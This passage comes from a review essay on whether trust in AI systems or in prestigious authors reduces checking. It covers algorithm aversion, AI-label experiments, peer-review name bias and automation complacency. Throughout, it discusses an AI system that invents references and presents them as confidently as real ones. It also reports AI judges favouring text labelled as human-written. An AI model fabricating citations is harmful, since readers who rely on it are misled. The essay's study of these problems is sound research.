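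Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The better AI was right 85% of the time by itself, while the recruiters who used it were right about 74% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its output. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

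Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The descriptions of the two systems differed in wording, such as "a few mistakes" versus "some mistakes", as well as in percentages, so nobody can tell which difference recruiters responded to. Practice probably didn't help them much in telling the systems apart either, because over eight applications an 85% system gets 6.8 right on average and a 75% system gets 6. He is more confident about the results for time and effort.

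His main point holds up well for this task. When a recruiter who is right 72% of the time disagrees with a system that is right 85% of the time, she is right in only about 32% of cases, assuming their mistakes are independent. When she disagrees with the 75% system, she is right in about 47%. Extra thought helps only if it considerably improves her judgement or if she can tell which disagreements to act on.

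More recent evidence also supports this view. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people online to classify statements as true or false, using an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua would predict, but this did little harm to their own judgement. They lost more accuracy by giving the confident predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own knowledge. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the others to people.

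The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from 2026, using the original participants' behaviour rather than running the experiment again. They estimated that the best mixture of people and AI would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

A recruiter who rereads a CV only gets a second, fairly unreliable opinion from herself, but the analyst can compare the tenth reference with an independent record and be right nearly every time. So although Collins's argument is a good reason for her not to overrule the system on a hunch, it is a poor reason to skip the comparison. She also can't leave the confident cases to the system, because it may present an invented reference as confidently as a real one.

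### The cost of overruling a correct system

Checking can also cause errors when the output is correct. Dell'Acqua told one group of recruiters that their AI had been right in more than 99% of cases, and they still rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Since that system reported the true answers, every rejection was a mistake.

Experts with an answer key can make the same mistake. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer from the expert who contributed it. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. When they tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, they first marked several of its answers wrong because they differed from the experts' answers. They then consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, the model's answer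 was right in all of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

Chandra and colleagues had verified the answers against something other than the model, as a careful checker should, but the answer key was wrong. The same can happen with references, because some genuine papers appear in no database. To allow for this, let *f* be the chance that a check wrongly rejects a genuine output and *M* the loss when that happens. A check is then worth making when

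*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* > *c*.

Suppose the analyst wrongly rejects 1% of genuine references and that losing one makes the briefing worth $500 less. At a fabrication rate of 2%, wrong rejections cost about $5 per check and reduce the value of checking the $5,000 reference from $80 to $75. At 0.1%, they still cost about $5, but catching fabrications saves only $4 per check, so checking does more harm than good even if it takes no time.

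The proportion of fakes among the references she rejects also changes. Out of 100,000 references at a 2% fabrication rate, she would reject 1,600 fakes and 980 genuine papers. At 0.1%, she would reject 80 fakes and 999 genuine papers, so more than nine in ten of her rejections would be wrong. With a system that good, a failed lookup is a reason to check again before deleting the reference, as the physicists did when they went back to the experts. A second check is also practical, because only about 1% of the references would need one.

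## The view that AI meets suspicion more than deference

Both views so far assume that the analyst trusts her system. A third view is that most people trust AI less than that. They judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, and they think less of a text once they learn that AI wrote it. If the analyst is like them, eight months of good briefings will not have made her less careful, and she is more likely to cut a genuine reference than to accept an invented one.

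### People who gave up on a better forecaster

The best-known evidence for this view is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory used application data to predict how well business students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, one group watched the model predict 15 students' results, another made its own predictions, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. After each prediction, participants learned the true result. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

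People who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.1 among people who had not. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. The pattern held when people chose between the model and another participant, and when they ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's predictions and the human ones saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

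These participants had far more reason to doubt the model than the analyst has to doubt her system. The model's predictions for the business students were off by about 23 percentile points on average, and anyone who watched saw the true result each time. An invented reference looks real until somebody looks it up. Algorithm aversion may therefore protect people from visible errors but not from undiscovered fabrications. The aversion could set in quickly once the analyst catches a fabrication, as it did for the person who gave up on a fact-checking tool after an early wrong verdict.

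People who dropped the model were not checking its work. They switched to human predictions, which in these studies were worse.

### The same advice from an algorithm and from people

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), by contrast, found that people relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Participants who thought the figure came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it. Those who thought it was the average guess of earlier participants moved theirs 30%. The results were similar for predictions of songs' chart positions (37% against 21%) and of how someone would rate a potential date (38% against 26%). The team also asked 119 researchers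 to predict the dating result, and on average they expected people to prefer the human advice.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in the later experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in the earlier studies who had no information about performance also preferred the model or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing any results, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another person's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. People seem to start out fairly willing to use an algorithm and to turn against it when they see it fail, so an analyst who has never caught her system in a mistake is probably still willing to use it.

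People who are willing to use an algorithm's advice do not necessarily defer to it, though. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, and participants would have done best to adopt its figure. They moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source. With algorithmic advice available, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

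The professionals were sticking to forecasts of their own. An experienced analyst may be just as stubborn about her cost estimates, but she has no prior estimate of whether a particular paper exists.

### What an AI label does to a text

More recent experiments have varied the label on a piece of writing instead of a number. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less interested in the policy, but the label had no detectable effect on their support for it.

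The penalty is small, and it may partly reflect unfamiliarity. In mid-2024, when the survey took place, about half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The penalty was roughly 0.08 points among participants who first read a short, neutral explanation of the technology, and about 0.24 among the others.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) found a larger effect in literature. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 AI models which passage in a pair better matched the intended style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

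| Labels shown | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Labeling GPT-4's version as human instead of AI raised its share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among AI models. The human label also named Queneau, so his fame may explain some of the effect on people. The AI judges showed much the same bias with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but Haverals and Martin did not repeat that test with people. When asked directly, the models in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) also rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms.

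Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments, with 76,142 participants, on how consumers respond to AI. They found a mild average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

### Suspicion without scrutiny

Suspicion helps the analyst only if it is directed at the fabricated references. The Debrief reported an experiment in which 433 people rated the credibility of posts on subjects such as food safety and heart health. An AI label made accurate posts seem less credible, but it often made false posts seem more credible. The label therefore narrowed the credibility gap between true and false posts, as the persuasion researchers would expect if people were scrutinising the posts less.

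The time people spent on Queneau's exercises also suggests that labels do not encourage close reading. Participants took about 116 seconds to reach a verdict when they did not know who had written the passages, and about 90 seconds when one was labeled as AI-written. They seem to have used the labels as a substitute for some of the reading.

General warnings do little better. In one of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues review, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another, the intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more useful and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. The analyst would at least know what to look up if warned that the system sometimes invents references.

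### "AI" in general and one system in particular

People who distrust newspapers may still believe the one they read every morning. Similarly, "AI" covers bad chatbots, fake photographs and everything a person has read about them, while the analyst has used her particular system for eight months. Her opinion of AI in general may be a poor guide to how she treats that system.

For its *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by humans. Yet half of those who had seen AI-generated answers in search results said they trusted them, and only a third said they always or often clicked through to the sources. Many of these people evidently dislike the idea of AI writing the news but accept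 its answers when they search.

Trust also varied by product. On average, 29% of respondents trusted ChatGPT and 18% trusted Google's Gemini. In the UK, more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it. The label in the British experiment named ChatGPT, so, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, readers may have been reacting to that product as well as to AI in general.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American AI users. General trust in AI was almost the same among users of each major product, at 35–37%, but people had clear preferences between named products. Of those who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54% and about 78%.

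Zou, who works for a private company, concludes that Claude in particular has to earn trust through use. The survey cannot establish this, because people may choose the assistants they already trust. It also asked how trustworthy the provider is, which includes how it handles personal information, and someone can trust a company with her data without thinking its product is accurate. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, against 17% of non-users, a comparison with the same self-selection problem. Still, these figures make it risky to predict how regular users behave from what the general public thinks of AI.

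Distrust does not stop people using AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in the industry had fallen since October 2025 while reported use continued to rise.

### Which tasks people leave to AI

The kind of task explains much of the disagreement between these studies. MIT Sloan (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues that covered more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and saw no need to tailor the answer to an individual. Forecasting a product's sales and identifying a painting's period met both conditions. When either condition failed, people tended to prefer a human.

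By this reasoning, people should be wary of AI as a journalist or novelist and more willing to rely on it for calculations, code and factual questions. Such reliance is not always careless, since a programmer can run the code to see if it works, but readers have to check a factual answer against another source.

Results from one of Queneau's exercises suggest that labels influence people less when a text contains something they can check. The rule was to avoid the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke it nine times. Only 6 of 33 people preferred that version when it was labelled as human-written, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labelled as AI-written. The AI judges preferred it more often with the human label (23 of 36) than with the AI label (11 of 38). These numbers are small, but the people apparently noticed the forbidden letters, and an invented reference has no such visible sign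 of error.

A briefing contains both kinds of work. The analyst may find the system's prose flat and rewrite every paragraph, yet leave the reference list alone because titles, authors and dates look like things a computer gets right. Her dislike of AI writing would not help her catch the fabricated tenth reference.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Pyae notes that earlier work had not directly tested whether trust reduces verification in everyday chatbot use. The label experiments did not test this either, because they measured ratings and choices instead of whether people looked anything up.

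A better experiment would give everyone the same briefings, some with invented references, and vary what participants knew about the source. Some would learn only that AI had written the briefings. Others would see the name of a product they knew. A third group would first use that product on a series of tasks and learn after each one whether it had been right. The product would be highly accurate for some of this group and mediocre for the rest. The researchers would log each time a participant checked a reference against an independent record, and which references each participant accepted.

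If general suspicion of AI determines how often people look up references, they should look up those from the product with the excellent record about as often as those from the unnamed AI. If they look up 30% of the product's references and 40% of the unnamed AI's, the good record has reduced checking despite any general suspicion. With one reference per person, the researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

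Some participants should also find a fabrication in the product's output partway through, since visible mistakes turned people against the statistical model. The researchers could then count how many correct briefings those participants read before they stop looking things up.

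## Whether the same content is judged differently under another name

A famous author's papers may earn high ratings because they are good, so the ratings alone are weak evidence of how closely anyone read them. Researchers can separate the effect of the name from the quality of the work by sending people identical content under different names. Much of this research concerns peer review, in which a journal asks experts to assess a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. Reviewers resemble the analyst more than the students in the persuasion experiments did, because scrutinising the text is their job.

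### A Nobel laureate and an unknown co-author

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, both at Chapman University. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Some saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. The paper was not online, so reviewers could not look up who had written it.

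The table covers the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, so they agreed to review the paper before they could see a name on it.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The name also affected what reviewers said about the paper's content. About one in five agreed that the data supported the conclusions when the paper carried Inoua's name, just over a third when it carried no name, and about six in ten when it carried Smith's. Reviewers therefore thought the same evidence was better under the laureate's name, and were not simply deciding that a laureate deserved to be published.

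Compared with no name, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points, and Inoua's raised it by about 17. A theory about trusted sources explains only the decrease.

Names also affected who agreed to review. Among researchers who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it were gentler than those who learned his name later, and 51.8% of them recommended rejection. An experiment that did not control for this self-selection would have underestimated the penalty for being unknown.

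Huber and colleagues tested one paper in one field, and the reviewers knew they were taking part in a study of peer review. Inoua is also dark-skinned and Smith light-skinned, so the researchers could not rule out an effect of skin colour.

### Published papers under invented names

A much older study is better known and harder to interpret. In 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported resubmitting 12 papers by researchers from prestigious American psychology departments to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with fictitious ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". The journals caught three papers as duplicates. They reviewed the other nine and rejected eight, with 16 of the 18 referees recommending rejection. Many referees complained of "serious methodological flaws", according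 to the abstract quoted in Organizations and Markets' *Blind Review Blindly Reviewing itself* (2013).

In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of peer-review experiments, Boudreau (2026) points out that these journals rejected about 80% of submissions anyway. If each of the nine papers had an 80% chance of rejection whatever name it carried, the journals would reject at least eight of them about 44% of the time. Published papers should do better than the average submission if referees agree about quality. But if acceptance depends heavily on which referees a paper gets, many published papers were partly lucky the first time.

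Peters and Ceci could not distinguish this bad luck from bias because they had no comparison group. They had planned to also submit rejected papers under famous authors' names, but editors discovered the study and their institution intervened.

More than the names had changed. An institute for human potential sounds less reputable than an obscure university, so the new affiliation may have hurt the papers' chances more than obscurity alone would have. The papers had also aged while their fields moved on. Some referees may even have recognised a paper and recommended rejection without saying why.

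The study cannot show why the second set of referees complained about the methods. The original referees may have overlooked real flaws, or seen them and thought them forgivable in work from a good department. Or the second set may have found fault because they expected to.

### Ordinary authors at physics journals

Few authors have a Nobel Prize, so the effect of Smith's name is weak evidence of how much names matter in general. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, studied a policy change that affected thousands of less famous authors. IOP Publishing, a large publisher of physics journals, began encouraging authors to remove their names from manuscripts. It introduced the policy journal by journal between November 2020 and December 2021, so the researchers could compare journals that had switched with those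 that had not, using data on 156,015 submissions to 57 journals.

This was a quasi-experiment because nobody assigned the policy at random and the manuscripts before and after it were different. The researchers grouped papers by how often others had cited the first author and estimated how the policy changed each group's chances.

| First author's citations | Change in positive first-round reviews | Change in acceptances |
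|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4 points | +5.6 points |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8 points | −4.6 points |
| Over 100 | −1.0 points | −2.2 points |

The changes for the most-cited group could easily be due to chance. All the figures understate the effect of removing a name, because only 22% of manuscripts submitted under the policy were anonymous. Smirnova and colleagues estimate that, for uncited authors who removed their names, anonymity raised the chance of a positive review by 9 percentage points and the chance of acceptance by 19. They assume that the policy affected decisions only through anonymity.

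Editors' screening decisions make the result more credible. Editors screen submissions before sending them to reviewers, and they could see the authors' names both before and after the change. The policy had no clear effect on these decisions, as one would expect if it worked by hiding names from reviewers.

Greater prestige does not always bring a greater advantage. Boudreau describes a trial at the *American Economic Review* in which hiding authors' names from referees reduced the acceptance rate from 14.1% to 10.6%. Hiding names made little difference to authors from the top five departments. Acceptance fell most for authors at near-top and mid-ranked universities, at foreign institutions and outside academia, although most of these estimates were imprecise.

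### A label that matters only when the reasoning is bad

All of these studies measured reviewers' verdicts, which can change even if reviewers read just as closely. To measure scrutiny, researchers need to compare good and bad content under the same name, as the persuasion experiments did.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Label Over Logic?* with 505 people in the United States. Each person rated the logic of 32 short comments on news stories on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. The researchers told four groups that the comments were written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance, and told a fifth group nothing about the source. In reality, humans had written all of the comments with AI assistance.

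Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label, averaging 3.84 overall. The last column of the table shows 3.84 minus each group's rating of the fallacious comments.

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 0.5 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 0.5 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 1.3 |
| AI | 2.53 | 1.3 |
| None | 2.40 | 1.4 |

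The human label raised only the ratings of bad arguments, which is what we would expect if people were reading less closely and missing the flaws. If the label had simply made people more generous, it should also have raised the ratings of sound comments, which had plenty of room to rise.

People who saw either of the labels that put the human first also spent less time on the comments, about 25 minutes compared with about 28 minutes for everyone else. They were just as confident in their ratings.

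Still, this doesn't prove that participants missed the flaws. Generosity could affect only the flawed arguments, because sound ones don't need it. A reader might notice the gap in the snake argument but give it a 3 because she assumes that a human commenter meant something more sensible. She might also finish sooner because she spent less time deciding how harshly to mark it. Asking participants to identify the faulty step before rating each comment would have helped to show whether they missed the flaws or excused them.

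The results cast some doubt on the idea that suspicion of AI protects people. Participants rated fallacies about as harshly with no label as with the AI label, but less harshly with the human labels. This matters for the analyst's briefing, which will reach the minister under her name. If he knows how she works, he will probably think of it as written by a human with AI assistance, and participants were as lenient toward fallacies under that label as under the purely human one.

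The artificial setting probably made participants more alert than usual. They had just read an introduction to logical fallacies, and half of the comments contained a fallacy. The flaws were also visible in the arguments themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether a human label stops people from looking things up.

### The language models barely moved

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to the language models GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels had almost no effect on the models' ratings of either kind of comment. The result held when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step or to act as expert evaluators.

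The models' advantage on this test was that a label could not easily make their ratings worse, but steady ratings are not necessarily good ones. People who saw no label rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones, a larger gap than any model's. Gemini's gap was 1.24 points, and the gaps for GPT-5.2 and Claude were about 0.7. People who saw a human label had a smaller gap than any of the models.

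Names can still influence language models. Authorship labels swayed the AI judges of Queneau's exercises far more than they swayed people. Those judges compared literary style, which has no clear right answer, whereas a fallacy is a definite fault in the text. This may partly explain why the two experiments had different results, but they also used different models.

### Looking less hard or judging more kindly

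Reviewers may have been kinder to Smith's paper because they trusted him and so checked it less carefully, as the theory of two routes to persuasion would suggest. Or they may have checked it just as carefully, found the same weaknesses, and given a distinguished economist the benefit of the doubt. This can be reasonable, since an author's record is some evidence that an odd step has a good explanation.

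The verdicts alone are not enough to tell whether Smith's name makes reviewers less likely to notice a weakness or less likely to reject the paper because of it. Suppose that, with no name on the paper, 60% of reviewers notice a serious weakness and 80% of those recommend rejection, which gives the observed rejection rate of 48%. The 23% rate under Smith's name could arise because only about 28% notice the weakness and 80% of those still recommend rejection, or because 60% still notice it but only about 38% of those recommend rejection.

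Huber and colleagues say they cannot identify the mechanism from their data. Reviewers took about 25 or 26 days to return their reports whichever name they saw, but the manuscript presumably sat unread for most of that time. The researchers also asked reviewers how many hours they had spent on the review, but did not report the answers.

Planting errors in a manuscript is a more direct test. Kanu Okike, of Kaiser Moanalua Medical Center in Hawaii, and his colleagues invented a study about surgical safety, put five subtle errors in it and sent it to reviewers for an orthopaedics journal. The supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, according to HealthDay's *Reviewers more likely to accept single blind manuscripts* (2016). The study's registration on Veeva, *Testing for the presence of authorship bias in peer review*, shows that the team had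 predicted that reviewers who saw these names would find fewer errors.

That prediction failed. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not, but that the two groups found the same number of errors. This seems to suggest that reviewers gave prestigious names the benefit of the doubt rather than checking the paper less carefully. But Okike told Retraction Watch, in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016), that both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average. When reviewers catch so few errors, a fall in scrutiny would be very hard to detect.

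In an earlier trial at the *British Medical Journal*, which Boudreau describes, Fiona Godlee and her colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal had recently accepted, and received 221 reviews. Reviewers found about two of the errors whether or not they could see the authors' names. Those who could not see the names were less likely to recommend rejection, the opposite of what Okike found. The authors were not chosen for their fame, so the trial provides little evidence about prestige, but it does show that hiding names can change reviewers' recommendations without changing how many errors they find.

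Some evidence suggests that names affect scrutiny instead. In a 1990 trial at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, two reviewers assessed each of 127 manuscripts, one with the authors' names and one without. Editors who did not know which reviewers had seen the names gave the reviews done without them an average grade of 3.5 out of 5, against 3.1 for the others. The difference was largest for how well reviewers had assessed the methods. But later trials found differences of only about a tenth of a point, and several studies at specialist medical journals found little or no effect on the length of reviews or the time spent on them.

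Planted errors can reveal a change in scrutiny if they are not too hard to find. In a 1977 experiment by Michael Mahoney, reviewers read versions of a paper with the same methods but different results. Every version contained the same kind of internal contradiction. About 71% of reviewers caught it when the results went against the paper's hypothesis, compared with about 31% when the results supported it. The groups were small and the experiment varied the results rather than the author's name, but the same method could test the effect of a name.

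The planted-error trials weakly suggest that people give a reputable name the benefit of the doubt, while the experiment with fallacies suggests that they scrutinise its work less. Boudreau concludes that researchers do not yet know which mechanism explains the effect of names in peer review. Researchers could settle this with a trial in which they plant errors that range from easy to hard to spot, ask reviewers to list every problem before giving a verdict, and record what the reviewers do as they work.

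| Measurement | If a famous name makes reviewers look less hard | If it earns the benefit of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | Fewer | The same number |
| Time spent reading | Less | The same |
| References and data looked up | Fewer | The same number |
| Verdicts of reviewers who found the same errors | The same | More favourable |

The last row matters because both things could happen at once. Reading time is the weakest of the four measures, since a reviewer might spend less time on the prose and more on the statistics.

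For invented references, the most important measure is how many items the checker looks up. An analyst who finds that the tenth paper does not exist has much less room for leniency than a reviewer who notices a weak argument, so she will miss the invention mainly if she never looks. Boudreau notes that peer reviewers seldom verify results directly and usually judge whether they are plausible. Okike's reviewers read a surgical study that had never taken place, and 68% of those who saw no names still recommended accepting it. Hiding the famous names made reviewers more critical of the paper but did not help them discover that the study was invented.

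## Whether a good record weakens monitoring of automated systems

The analyst's system may not have a famous name, but she has noticed nothing wrong in eight months of its briefings. Psychologists have mostly studied the effect of such a record in aviation, where pilots supervise equipment that works nearly all the time. NASA's aviation incident reporting scheme had a code for complacency by 1976. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports that the scheme's manual described complacency as self-satisfaction based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Much of the later disagreement is about how to tell that the assumption was unjustified.

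### Complacency, bias and attention

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following an automated aid's wrong advice, or overlooking what it failed to flag.

Suppose the analyst's department buys a program that checks reference lists and flags suspicious entries. If she gradually stops testing the references it has passed, even though some still need testing, she is complacent. If she accepts the tenth reference as a real paper because the program passed it, she makes an omission error. If the program flags a genuine paper as fake and she deletes it without checking, she makes a commission error. Omission and commission errors are the two forms of automation bias.

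Complacency and omission errors are hard to tell apart in this example. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that the two overlap because attention is central to both. People with several tasks cannot attend to all of them at once, so when one seems to run itself, they move their attention to the others. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages them to do it again. This explains why complacency appears mainly when other work competes for attention, and why experts are prone to it as well as beginners.

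Inattention does not explain every case in which a person follows an automated aid's wrong advice. She may have cut her cross-checks short, or looked at the contrary evidence without taking it in. But she may also have noticed the evidence and believed the aid anyway, much as a reviewer might notice a weakness in a laureate's paper and forgive it.

### Two hours at a simulated console

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. Forty people spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

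After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using the one whose reliability alternated. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

The 1992 report describes an earlier run of the same design with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The routine caught either 14 or 9 of them, leaving 2 or 7 for the person to catch. The person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key. After the first 40 minutes, people with the alternating routine were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but still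 caught fewer malfunctions than the alternating group.

The researchers had also told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel because the monitoring was automated, but warned that the automation was not completely reliable. This instruction probably encouraged people to neglect the gauges, but it cannot explain the difference between the groups because both received it.

One result counts against citing these experiments as evidence that a good record makes people careless. Within the constant group, people whose routine caught 14 of 16 malfunctions did no worse than people whose routine caught 9, so the better record apparently didn't make them less attentive. The groups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. But the researchers had predicted an effect of consistency, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of something when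 they repeatedly encounter it in the same form. On this account, people stop watching a system because its behaviour never seems to change, and this may happen even with a mediocre system.

The analyst's system has been consistent and, as far as she knows, good. The simulator results suggest that she would watch it more closely if its quality visibly varied, but they do not show that she would do so if it were consistently a little worse.

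### A single failure

Even the better routine in the 1992 experiment missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. That failure rate would be unacceptable in an airliner, and people may behave differently when failures are rare. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore had people monitor a system that failed only once in a 30-minute session.

One group steered, managed fuel and monitored the engine gauges at the same time. This group was worse at noticing the one automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when the gauges were under manual control. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. A second group only monitored the gauges and did equally well early and late.

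So the effect of competing tasks did not depend on an unrealistic number of failures. The decline over time is less clearly due to trust in automation. A third group, which did only a simple watch-keeping task, also got worse towards the end, and people lose concentration during dull work whether or not they trust a machine to do it.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, come closest to testing the effect of a good record. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistically high reliability severely impaired monitoring, which also got worse as people gained experience with the system. People did worst on the displays that took the most mental effort to interpret.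 In the 1992 comparison, the automation never caught more than 87.5% of malfunctions, so the study could easily have missed an effect that only appears with much more reliable systems.

As reliability rose, people trusted the automation more and monitored it less well. In the dissertation behind this research, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) adds that people who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were worse monitors overall. These findings don't establish that trust caused the poor monitoring. The participants' trust was not assigned, and a more reliable system also has fewer failures to find, which can make each failure harder to detect regardless of trust.

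### People miss what they seldom find

In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed that in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, they miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

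The finding matters because detection fell even though looking for the target was the participants' whole job. In the formula for the chance of a miss, 1 − *c* × *d*, the chance of checking (*c*) stayed at 1 while the detection rate (*d*) fell from 93% to 70%. If the analyst kept looking up half of her references, a drop of that size would raise her chance of missing a fake from about 54% to 65%.

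Experts doing their real work show a similar effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), 14 radiologists at an urban hospital agreed to have test cases slipped into their breast-screening workload. Over nine months, the researchers inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

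| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory session found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The frequency of cancer differed between the two settings, but the radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that people should be more motivated when they believe the patients are real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic.

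The radiologists may have demanded stronger evidence before flagging a case. That is sensible when cancer is rare, because most faint marks are then harmless, and it would also explain why they flagged fewer healthy cases. But it probably doesn't explain the whole increase in misses. Under the standard statistical model of detection, enough added caution to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to only about 17%. The rest of the increase suggests that the radiologists had also become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. This calculation is rough, because the change in false alarms was small enough to be due to chance.

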